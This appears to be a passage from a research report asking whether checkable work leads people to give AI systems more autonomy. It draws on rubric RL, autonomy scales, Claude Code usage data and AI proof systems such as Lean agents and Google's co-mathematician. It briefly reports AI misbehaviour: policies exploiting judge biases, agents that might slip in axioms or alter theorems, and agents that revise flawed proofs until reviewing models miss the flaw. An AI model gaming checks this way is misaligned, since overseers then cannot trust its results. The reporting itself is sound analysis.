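$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The judge's score for a response is the response's true quality plus the judge's biases, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, plus random error. Training raises the score, but it can do so by exploiting the biases while true quality stays the same or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects this by tracking the scores of the training judge and a stronger judge during training. A constant bias would shift a judge's whole curve by the same amount, so it can't explain why the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall. To reduce the problem, the paper leaves out some rubric items at random at each step, so that the checklist keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs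 faulty rubric items before training begins.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changes the checklist during training. It starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares the new model's responses in pairs, which is easier than scoring each one. Training with fixed rubrics stopped helping after a few hundred steps, but this method was still improving the model after 1,000. Human judges preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and its HealthBench score rose by 14.6%. The model had only about 4 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how much the largest models would gain. But the method improved creative writing, where readers aren't expected to agree, without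 an answer key, new human ratings or a stronger judge.

Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists, because they can reward the working as well as the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone.

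## What makes a system autonomous, and whether that depends on checkability

Premise 2a connects whether someone can judge the result of a piece of work with how much of the work people leave to the system. To test this connection, it helps to describe autonomy without mentioning checks.

A system's autonomy is its share of the decisions in a piece of work: what to aim for, how to split up the job, what to do at each step, whether the result is good enough, and when to stop. Suppose a librarian wants to remove duplicate entries from a catalogue. If she hands the whole job to an AI system, it decides where to start, which entries to merge, whether the result is good enough, and when to stop. If she goes through the catalogue herself and asks the system only whether two particular entries describe the same edition, she makes the other decisions. There is usually no way to calculate the system's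 share, because people don't agree on how to weigh choosing a goal against merging two entries, so it is more useful to list who decides what.

### Levels, stages and roles

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment by remote control. The scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) sorts software work into five levels by how people and AI divide control, and matches each level to a range on the older scale.

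A single scale works badly for a system that is automatic in some respects and manual in others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Choosing the goal is not one of the four. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and its level can differ from the others in the same system. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, collects traffic data and compares routes automatically, recommends one, and leaves the driving to the driver. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the levels mainly by how they affect the performance of the people involved.

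Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. To compare the levels, they keep the model, its software tools and its computer the same, and each time ask the agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans the research and finds the reports. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a page when asked.
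- Level 2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user might hand over the reading, keep the data analysis, and take over the agent's part at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads. It asks the user which topics to pursue and whether the references look reliable, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a password or a yes to the report format it has picked.
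- Level 5, observer: the agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can decide how autonomous an agent should be separately from how capable it should be.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separate a system's autonomy from its efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. They adapt their 0-to-5 autonomy scale from the one car engineers use for self-driving. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, because it can do many more kinds of task but needs a person to start each one and verify the output.

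These schemes treat the choice of goal differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put a system's ability to generate its own goals at the top of their scale for goal complexity, which is separate from autonomy. Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent makes every decision about how to do the work, but the user still makes the request. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is easier to believe if full autonomy includes choosing the goal. This report counts that choice as part of full autonomy, because an agent that decides what is worth doing takes over a decision that people would otherwise make.

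### Capability, running time and number of steps

AutoGPT ran by itself but lost its place in its own to-do list, so it was autonomous but not very capable. Feng and colleagues use the opposite case, an excellent agent that must consult its user before every action, to show that an agent can score highly on benchmarks without being very autonomous.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design decision, but their proposed way of measuring it fits that definition badly. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen pass mark, a person gives it increasing help until it passes, and the least help it needs determines its level. A more capable agent would need less help and so get a higher level, even if its developer had designed it to ask about everything. The test usefully measures how much autonomy an agent could handle, rather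 than how much its developer chose to give it.

An agent may be able to handle much more than people let it do. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was nearly five hours when Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) appeared in February. Anthropic found that a typical turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's reflects the difficulty of a task done with nobody present, while a turn's length is elapsed time. It still concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

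How long a system runs is a poor guide to its autonomy. Anthropic sells a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast, so the model could make all the same decisions in less than half the time.

A harder case is a solver, a program that searches for an answer to a precisely stated problem. Suppose a school uses one to find out whether any timetable can fit 30 teachers into 12 rooms without a clash. The solver tries billions of partial timetables and finds on the third day that none exists. By a simple count, it made nearly all the decisions, because it chose which lesson to place next at every step. But those choices affected only how long the search took, since a correct solver that finishes gives the same answer whatever order it searches in. The school chose the constraints, and leaving one out could have changed the answer. If we count only decisions that could change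 the answer the school gets, the solver has very little autonomy.

Feng and colleagues' definition leads to the opposite conclusion, since they measure autonomy by how far the developer designed a system to run without its user. They say an agent that can only use a calculator may be highly autonomous if it processes large numbers of sums in the background, unsupervised. By that measure, the solver would be too. Much of this disagreement is about how large a piece of work to consider. The solver works alone on its one question, but that question is a small part of planning the school year. The larger piece matters more for the argument about tools and agents, since a calculator is still a tool when its user leaves it to do the arithmetic.

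The number of steps an agent takes is a similarly misleading measure of its autonomy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute them to the user or to Claude. When users made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, Claude still took about eight actions per prompt. When Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do, it took about 16. More steps go with more autonomy, but an agent can take eight steps in a row and decide very little.

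A coding agent that asks before each change is a directed system only if the person reads the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the requests for permission to run a command. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, and people working on their own code may take more care than paid testers. Users do appear to exercise judgment over plans, since they reject 39% of those Claude presents, but the agent in effect decides which individual commands to run, even though the user formally approves them.

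### One lemma in four arrangements

Suppose a language model uses Lean, a proof assistant, to work on the lemma that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, so that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The model, the lemma and Lean stay the same throughout.

In the first arrangement, a mathematician states the lemma in Lean, decides to prove it by induction, and proves the case $n = 1$ herself. The next odd number after the first $n$ is $2n + 1$, so what remains is to show that

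$$n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n+1)^2$$

She asks the model for this one step, the model writes it, and Lean accepts it.

In the second, she gives the model the lemma and asks for a plan. It suggests induction. She would rather have a proof that also works for other evenly spaced numbers, so she tells it to write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the $n$ columns adds up to $2n$, so twice the sum is $2n^2$. The model fills in the details.

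In the third case, she states the lemma and leaves. The model picks a method, tries it, reads Lean's error messages, tries again, and stops when Lean accepts the proof.

In the fourth, she asks an agent to build a library of useful facts about sums. The agent decides that this lemma belongs in the library, states it, proves it, and moves on to sums of cubes.

| Decision | One step | Agreed plan | Lemma only | Agent picks |
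|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which lemma to prove | Mathematician | Mathematician | Mathematician | Agent |
| Which method to use | Mathematician | Mathematician, after a suggestion | Model | Agent |
| How to write the steps | Mathematician, except one | Model | Model | Agent |
| Whether the proof is valid | Lean | Lean | Lean | Lean |
| When to stop | Mathematician | Mathematician | Model | Agent |

Lean applies the same rules to a proof whether or not the mathematician is watching. The lemma is therefore equally checkable in all four arrangements, even though the model makes almost none of the decisions in the first and almost all of them in the last.

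The fourth arrangement does add something that Lean cannot check, which is whether the theorems are worth proving. An agent could fill the library with valid proofs that the first seven odd numbers add up to 49, the first eight to 64, and so on, and Lean would accept them all. If the agent also writes the formal statements, nobody has checked them for a faithfulness gap. As the agent takes over more decisions, some of them are likely to be harder to check than the original task. The whole job then becomes harder to check, even though the proof of the lemma is as easy to check as before.

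### Advice on a policy, and an agent that decides it

The same comparison works for tasks with no easy check. Suppose a town council is considering raising the price of parking from £1 to £2 an hour. The effect on shops will take months to appear, and a new supermarket might open in the meantime. Residents also disagree about how much trade they would give up for less traffic. A program can count the parked cars, but it can't settle whether the change was a good idea.

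A council can use AI here in three ways. It can ask a model what happened in similar towns and then debate and vote. It can ask for a recommendation and usually follow it. Or it can let an agent set the charge, with access to the payment system and permission to change the charge every month as it thinks best. The AI has far more autonomy in the last case, but the policy is equally hard to judge in all three.

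An agent can carry out a choice without making it. If the council votes for £2 and an agent then changes the price in the payment system, the agent has acted on the world but decided nothing important. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate efficacy by comparing a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars, and a medical system that suggests diagnoses for a doctor to review with one that administers treatment. A system that executes trades or administers treatment also gains autonomy if it takes over the decision that the investor or the doctor used to make, which is what usually worries people about such systems.

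Feng and colleagues' example, a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, is a better-developed case of the same kind, although they don't use it to make this point. Two good economists could write quite different reports, and no program could determine which was right. Yet the agent can take on the request at all five levels.

### The four combinations

The two notions give four combinations, and a real system fits each one.

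| | Person directs | System largely autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | Claude Code repairing a program that fails a test, while the user chooses the fix and reviews each edit | Nuro's overnight agents, which try to raise the score on an automatic metric |
| **Not checkable** | ChatGPT-3.5 giving career advice | The AI Scientist, which writes research papers |

According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro leaves its research agents running overnight, and by morning they return finished code changes for review. People choose the metric and read the code, but the agents decide what to try. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, proposes a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. A program can confirm that the code runs, but not that the idea was worth pursuing. Both systems work within limits that people set, so neither is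 fully autonomous.

Taken as a rule, premise 2a implies that the top-left cell should be empty, because checkable work belongs to autonomous agents. One system in that cell refutes the rule. Likewise, one system in the bottom-right cell refutes the converse, that an autonomous system must be doing checkable work. Checkability and autonomy are logically independent.

Autonomy and checkability could still be correlated in practice. Imagine 100 AI systems, of which 45 work autonomously on checkable tasks, 45 work under direction on tasks that nobody can easily check, and 5 are in each of the other two cells. Every cell of the table is still filled, but 90% of the systems doing checkable work are autonomous, against 10% of the rest. Premise 3 compares how fast two kinds of system improve, and a strong tendency is enough for that comparison. So a defender can give up the rule and claim only that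 checkable work usually goes to autonomous agents, which single examples can't refute.

### How much autonomy users grant

The best available data on what people delegate come from Anthropic, and most of them concern software, which is unusually checkable. In the 400,000 sessions, which ran from October 2025 to April 2026, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Although tests can show whether code works, people still made most of the decisions about what the code was for. Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which it says are a substantial share of use, so the 70% applies to people who had already chosen to stay involved.

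People also grant a system more autonomy as they get used to it. In the February study, new users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. They had largely stopped approving each action in advance and instead stepped in when something went wrong. An approval setting is therefore only a rough measure of autonomy, since a user who has turned off every approval prompt may still be watching and redirecting the work.

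Better models explain only part of the change. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic points out that this growth was smooth, whereas capability alone would be expected to produce a jump at each new release. It suggests that users were also learning to trust the system and giving it more ambitious tasks. This fits Feng and colleagues' view that the same system can work at several levels of autonomy, although here users as well as the developer were choosing the level. Claude's own behaviour also played a part, since it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

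Product defaults have since moved towards autonomy. The February figures date from when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second program reviews each action and blocks those it classes as risky. Anthropic found that, before this change, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

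Beyond Claude Code, Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions taken by systems that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering.

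Claude scored the actions, which cover many sorts of work, from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Retrieving patient records for someone who asked for them averaged 3.2 for autonomy, though it is easy to confirm that a record belongs to the right patient. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7. But these averages can't show whether checkability and autonomy go together, because Anthropic did not score the actions for how easily anyone could check the result. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests that people find it easier to trust an agent in software because they can run the code, and that agents may spread more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where verifying the output takes more effort.

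## Proof assistants and solvers that mathematicians direct

Mathematics has the soundest checks of any field, so premise 2a is most likely to hold there. If checkable work tends to go to autonomous agents, mathematicians should by now be handing their proofs to systems that work alone. Some are, but others use the same checkers, and sometimes the same models, for mathematics they direct themselves.

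### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematician who uses Lean starts by writing the statement in Lean's formal language. The lemma about odd numbers from the previous section, together with a proof, takes four lines:

```lean
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first line is the theorem, that the sum of 2i + 1 for i from 0 to n − 1, which is 1 + 3 + 5 and so on, equals n². The rest is a proof by induction. The line beginning with `zero` covers the empty sum. In the last line, `ih` is the assumption that the formula holds for n. `rw` separates the final term from the sum and replaces the rest with n², and `ring` confirms by algebra that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

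Commands such as `ring`, called tactics, are programs that look for a piece of the proof and write it out in full detail. Some tactics are long and complicated, and any of them could contain a mistake, so Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, a much smaller program that checks each step against a short list of logical rules. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't get a false theorem past a correct kernel. The same protection applies when a language model writes the proof, so even if 99 of its 100 attempts are wrong, the mathematician loses only some computing time.

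She can leave part of a proof blank by writing `sorry`, which Lean treats as proved but flags with a warning. If she replaces `ring` with `sorry`, for example, she can confirm that the rest of the argument fits together and do the algebra later. But `sorry` will "prove" anything, including 1 = 2, so the proof isn't complete until she has replaced every `sorry`. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a website for trying out five proof assistants. Its Check button accepts a file with gaps. Its Prove button searches for a way to fill a gap, confirms that nothing outside the gap has changed, and has a separate verifier check the theorem again.

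Such precautions matter more when a system writes the whole file, because it could add a convenient axiom or quietly change the theorem. The tool SafeVerify replays the proof through the kernel, compares each statement with the one requested, and rejects any axiom not on an approved list.

For a long proof, mathematicians first write a blueprint, a plan that divides the argument into definitions and lemmas and records how they depend on each other. Once the lemmas that a given lemma relies on are in place, anyone can work on it, and nobody has to read a colleague's proof to know that it is valid. The blueprint's author decides the structure of the argument, and contributors decide only how to prove individual lemmas. A mathematician working with an AI system can therefore write a detailed blueprint and delegate the small steps, or give the system the final theorem and let it write the blueprint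 too.

### How a checker tests a solver's answer

A SAT solver answers the narrower question of whether some combination of true and false values for a set of statements meets every condition on a list. The problem is NP-complete, and Jutla and Sharma (2026), in *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough*, point out that reasoning about a formula with hundreds of variables may take exponential time in the worst case.

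If the solver finds a combination that works, anyone can check it against the conditions. A report that no combination works is harder to trust, because solvers are complicated programs and have had bugs, so modern solvers also write a certificate.

Suppose that there are two statements, a and b, and four conditions:

1. a is true or b is true.
2. a is true or b is false.
3. a is false or b is true.
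4. a is false or b is false.

The certificate has two lines. The first is "a is true". To test it, the checker sets a to false. Condition 1 then forces b to be true and condition 2 forces it to be false, so the checker accepts the line and adds it to the list. The second line is "contradiction". Since a is now true, condition 3 forces b to be true and condition 4 forces it to be false, so no combination of values satisfies all the conditions. The checker does not need to search, because at each line it only follows forced consequences. Checkers can be so simple that researchers have proved some of them correct inside proof assistants.

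In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize. A Pythagorean triple is a set of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In the version given to a solver, each number has a statement that is true if the number is red. Each triple then gives two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue.

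The answer is no. A suitable colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. There are 2^7,825 ways to colour that range, far too many to try, so Heule and his colleagues designed a rule for dividing the problem into about a million cases and ran a solver on them for about two days, using 800 processor cores. The certificate took up roughly 200 terabytes.

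Like the school's timetable solver in the previous section, this solver had very little autonomy, since mathematicians chose the question, the translation and the rule for splitting the problem up. The check was reliable, but it took a great deal of computing because the certificate was very long.

### Twenty-two million small questions

In September 2024 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started the Equational Theories Project, in which a large group of people used automatic provers together with Lean. They studied laws that may hold for an operation that combines two things into one, as addition does. Examples are the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and the associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). They listed 4,694 laws that use the operation up to four times and asked, for each ordered pair of different laws, whether every operation that obeys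 the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 questions, or 22,028,942.

Many of the answers are easy. The commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, as the game of rock, paper, scissors shows. Let x ∘ y be the winner of x against y, or x itself if they are the same. The order of the players doesn't matter. But (rock ∘ paper) ∘ scissors is paper ∘ scissors, which is scissors, while rock ∘ (paper ∘ scissors) is rock ∘ scissors, which is rock.

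Volunteers wrote programs that searched for small counterexamples, and used existing automatic provers to find implications that hold. These methods left a few cases unresolved, for which people had to invent new constructions. By April 2025 the group had a Lean proof for every answer. About 37% of the implications hold.

Lean mattered here because there were many contributors. Tao could accept a proof from a stranger, or from a stranger's program, without reading it. This made it easier for many people to work together, and they decided what to investigate and which methods to try. A sound checker removes the need to trust whoever produced the proof, whether that is a volunteer, a student or an autonomous agent.

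Mathematicians have also used machine learning in this way. The clearest example in the survey *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) uses RL. To refute conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines), a researcher wrote each graph as a string of zeros and ones and had an RL algorithm search for one that broke the conjecture. A short calculation confirms any counterexample the algorithm finds. The researcher chose the conjecture and designed the score that guided the search. The survey also describes a method in which a mathematician who suspects that two quantities are related trains a neural network to predict one from the other, then examines which inputs the prediction depends on. A group used this method to find a new relationship in knot theory. The network provided only a hint, and people had to find the exact statement and the proof.

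### What mathematicians want, and what they do

The people in these projects chose to direct their software. To find out how common that preference is, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, surveyed people with some experience of formalization, which means translating ordinary proofs into a language such as Lean. In October and November 2025, they recruited through X, mathematics mailing lists and professors who teach Lean. Forty people replied, from undergraduates to professional mathematicians. The researchers removed nine who had no experience of formalization or gave no substantial answers. Of the remaining 31, 27 gave a usable answer about the workflow they would like.

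Of these 27, four said they would never want to use AI, and 18 wanted to keep creative or strategic control while using it. Together, these 22 make up 81.5% (the paper prints 81.7%). The combined figure has since become a standard argument for building tools that mathematicians direct, but it includes the four who would never want to use AI. The 18 who support directed AI make up 66.7%.

About 70% of respondents wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only about 41% mentioned using it to discover proofs. This fits a weak version of premise 2a, since people were most willing to delegate the part that Lean checks completely. It doesn't fit the stronger version, in which the mathematician no longer takes part.

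The survey is limited evidence because its sample was tiny and self-selected. The researchers sorted open-ended answers into categories, which they admit involves subjective judgment. The survey came before the surge in coding agents, and respondents who had seen only weaker tools might now be willing to delegate more. Their preferences also don't necessarily predict what mathematicians will do, because those who want to keep control may find that colleagues who give it up publish faster.

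In the summer of 2025, Collins and colleagues also gave seven participants six mathematical problems with ordinary written proofs and asked them to write both the statements and the proofs in Lean. Each participant did three problems with any AI tools they liked and three without, in separate weeks, and sent in screen recordings. With the AI tools, the chance of a correct formalization rose by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50), but there was no clear difference in the time taken. Everyone had Lean in both weeks, so the improvement came from the AI.

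Five of the seven participants did most of the formalization themselves and used AI for small completions or to find existing lemmas. Another let the AI do nearly all of it, with occasional corrections, and got only one problem right with AI. This participant had little experience of Lean or mathematics, so the study can't show whether the way of working or the inexperience caused this result.

One participant used Kimina Prover, a model trained with RL to write Lean proofs, and described handing it any lemma that seemed "sufficiently easy". The same training that could have gone into an autonomous agent had produced a tool that a person used for single steps. The participant also used a companion tool that translates statements into Lean. They found even its wrong translations helpful, though a checker would have scored them zero, because they pointed to definitions in Lean's library that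 the participant hadn't considered.

### Systems built for a mathematician to steer

Since that study, several groups have built agents for people who want to stay in charge of a proof. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), the mathematician supplies a proposition and agents suggest strategies, which she can edit, merge or discard before choosing one. The agents then work with her on a blueprint. At any point she can give a single claim in the blueprint to an autonomous proving agent, so she decides how much of the proof to give it.

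Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, criticise existing Lean agents for leaving the mathematician "at the endpoints of the process", stating a target and inspecting the result. Lea lets the mathematician step in while the agent is running, by editing the proof, refusing an action, rewriting part of the blueprint or changing the strategy in a chat window.

They tested it on a formula about partitions. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. If p(n) is the number of partitions of n, then

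$$\sum_{n \ge 0} p(n)\,q^n = 1 + \frac{q}{(1-q)^2} + \frac{q^4}{(1-q)^2(1-q^2)^2} + \frac{q^9}{(1-q)^2(1-q^2)^2(1-q^3)^2} + \cdots$$

The identity can be seen by drawing a partition as rows of dots, one row for each part, with the longest at the top. The Durfee square is the largest square of dots that fits into the top left corner, and s is its side length. Each term on the right counts the partitions with one value of s, starting from s = 0 for the empty partition. For n = 4, the term with s = 1 contributes 4 and the term with s = 2 contributes 1, because only 2 + 2 contains a two-by-two square. The total is 5, which is the number of partitions of 4.

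A human reader can follow the argument from a diagram, but Lean's library did not define such diagrams. The mathematician outlined the proof in a few informal messages, and Lea, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced a complete Lean proof over three sessions. It started 38 sub-agents, which are extra copies of the model that work on limited tasks. The mathematician sent 28 messages, most of which confirmed a definition or an approach that the agent had proposed. Only one sub-agent needed substantive correction. It had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the intended formula, and Lean accepted the proof because the restatement was true.

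The mathematician supplied the target and the outline of the argument and approved every important definition, while the agent chose nearly everything else. In Feng and colleagues' terms, this is closer to an agent that consults its user than to a tool the user controls. Approval can mean little, as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code suggests, but this mathematician was an expert and did reject a result. The ratio of 28 messages to 38 sub-agents partly reflects the test's design, because the mathematician deliberately said little to see what Lea could do. Patel and colleagues assessed their own system on one theorem, with no comparison group. They add that the proof would need cleaning up to meet the standards of Lean's main library.

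Their other application works inside the program many mathematicians use to write their papers, and its documentation gives a good example of how a checker can help the author. An author claims that if d divides n, then d ≤ n, and asks Lea to formalize it. Lea returns a disproof, because 1 divides 0 but is greater than 0. The author decides to repair the claim by adding the condition that n is at least 1, and the proof then succeeds.

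Directing an agent can take much more effort than Lea's 28 messages. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalizes research in economics and computation, used more than 2,000 prompts to direct OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in about 30 sessions between late April and early June 2026. Some corrections that users kept repeating became standing instructions to the agent, such as when to save its work.

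### Google's AI co-mathematician

Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe a larger system, built at Google on its Gemini models. It is meant to help mathematicians with their own research, including searching the literature, experimenting with examples and choosing a question. A mathematician talks to a coordinating agent, which asks exactly what they want to prove and proposes goals for them to approve. It then sets other agents to work on the goals in parallel. The mathematician can send new instructions at any time, and the coordinator asks for help when the agents are stuck.

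Marc Lackenby, one of its early users, tried it on an open problem about finite groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, and mathematicians often describe one by listing some basic operations and some rules. For example, one operation, a, and the rule that doing a twice changes nothing describe a group with two members: doing nothing and doing a. Without the rule, each repetition of a would give a new member, and the group would be infinite. A description is "just finite" if the group is finite but removing any one of the rules would make it infinite. If we add the rule that doing a four times changes nothing, the description is no longer just finite, because we can remove that rule and still have a finite group. The question was whether every finite group has a just finite description.

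Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system started one group of agents on a proof and another on a disproof. The first result was an attempted proof that one of the system's reviewing agents had marked as wrong. Lackenby read it anyway, saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and realised from the reviewer's criticism that he knew how to fill the gap. He explained how, and the system wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. He then generalised the result, added examples, and had the system review the final version, where it found two minor mistakes.

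This is the best case of augmentation in mathematics so far, because each side's contribution is clear. The system found a strategy that Lackenby admired, and he saw that a failed proof had nearly succeeded. But it is a single success chosen by the system's developers, and Zheng and colleagues say that other users found the system less effective. A stronger model might have filled the gap in the proof without his help.

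The check was weaker than Lean's because all the system's proofs are informal and its reviewers are language models. Zheng and colleagues report that an agent that can't repair a flawed argument sometimes revises it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. At other times the agents and reviewers disagree endlessly, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. Lackenby's knowledge of the field was therefore part of the checking, and he thought the system worked best for users who know the area.

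The same system can run without a mathematician. For a benchmark test, its developers removed the opening conversation, made "solve the problem" the only goal, and set a limit of 48 hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation, then ran it on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems with answers that a program can check. It solved 23 of 48 (48%), a record in May 2026. The underlying Gemini model scored 19% on its own, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the full system had no limit on computing.

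In these two uses, the system worked alone where a program could check its answers and with a person where the proof was informal. A defender of premise 2a could point to this pattern, but it reflects how people test systems more than what the work requires. A benchmark has to remove the person to measure the system, so benchmark scores will always come from autonomous runs.

### Provers that work alone

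Lean is also excellent for training models, because its kernel accepts or rejects each attempted proof and nobody has to supply an answer key or pay a rater. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, learned this way from millions of problems that a program had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it generated variations and trained on those before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. People translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof found the proofs on its own, taking up to three days.

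Other provers followed. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025, enough for a gold medal. Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. According to Patel and colleagues, it consists of Claude Code with added tools for Lean, so the same program that many software developers direct closely can work through a whole Putnam paper. Its developers let an expert revise the blueprint between runs, and they found that the proofs focused too much on getting the result and needed an expert to simplify them.

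Competition problems have known answers and are designed to be solvable in a few hours. OpenAI moved on to research problems in February 2026, when it attempted First Proof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had drawn from their own specialised research. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. In August it announced solutions to ten problems on which it said there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the mathematical arguments to the model and says that company staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no `sorry`.

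OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 a problem, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. If it had tried 200, each solution would have cost closer to $40,000.

OpenAI was more open about this in October, when it released 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most followed one fixed procedure, and the average result used about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

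By the definition in the previous section, this is a high degree of autonomy but not full autonomy. OpenAI chose the problems and decided which results to publish, while the model chose the methods and wrote the arguments. In the table of four ways to prove a lemma, this case belongs in the column where the mathematician states the lemma and leaves.

Much of this work did not go through a sound checker. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half the results were released without full verification. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because the kernel would have rejected the step. The model therefore worked alone even where nobody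 had applied the best available check, which weakens the idea that a sound check is what allows a system to work autonomously.

The time needed to apply that check may be falling quickly. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026) estimated in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that formalizing a proof typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. These times can't be compared directly with Klowden and Tao's estimate, because most of the 88 hours went on finding the argument, but 17 hours is very little for a proof of this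 importance. If formalization becomes this fast in general, it will help people who direct their tools as well as systems that work alone.

### Which arrangement will prevail

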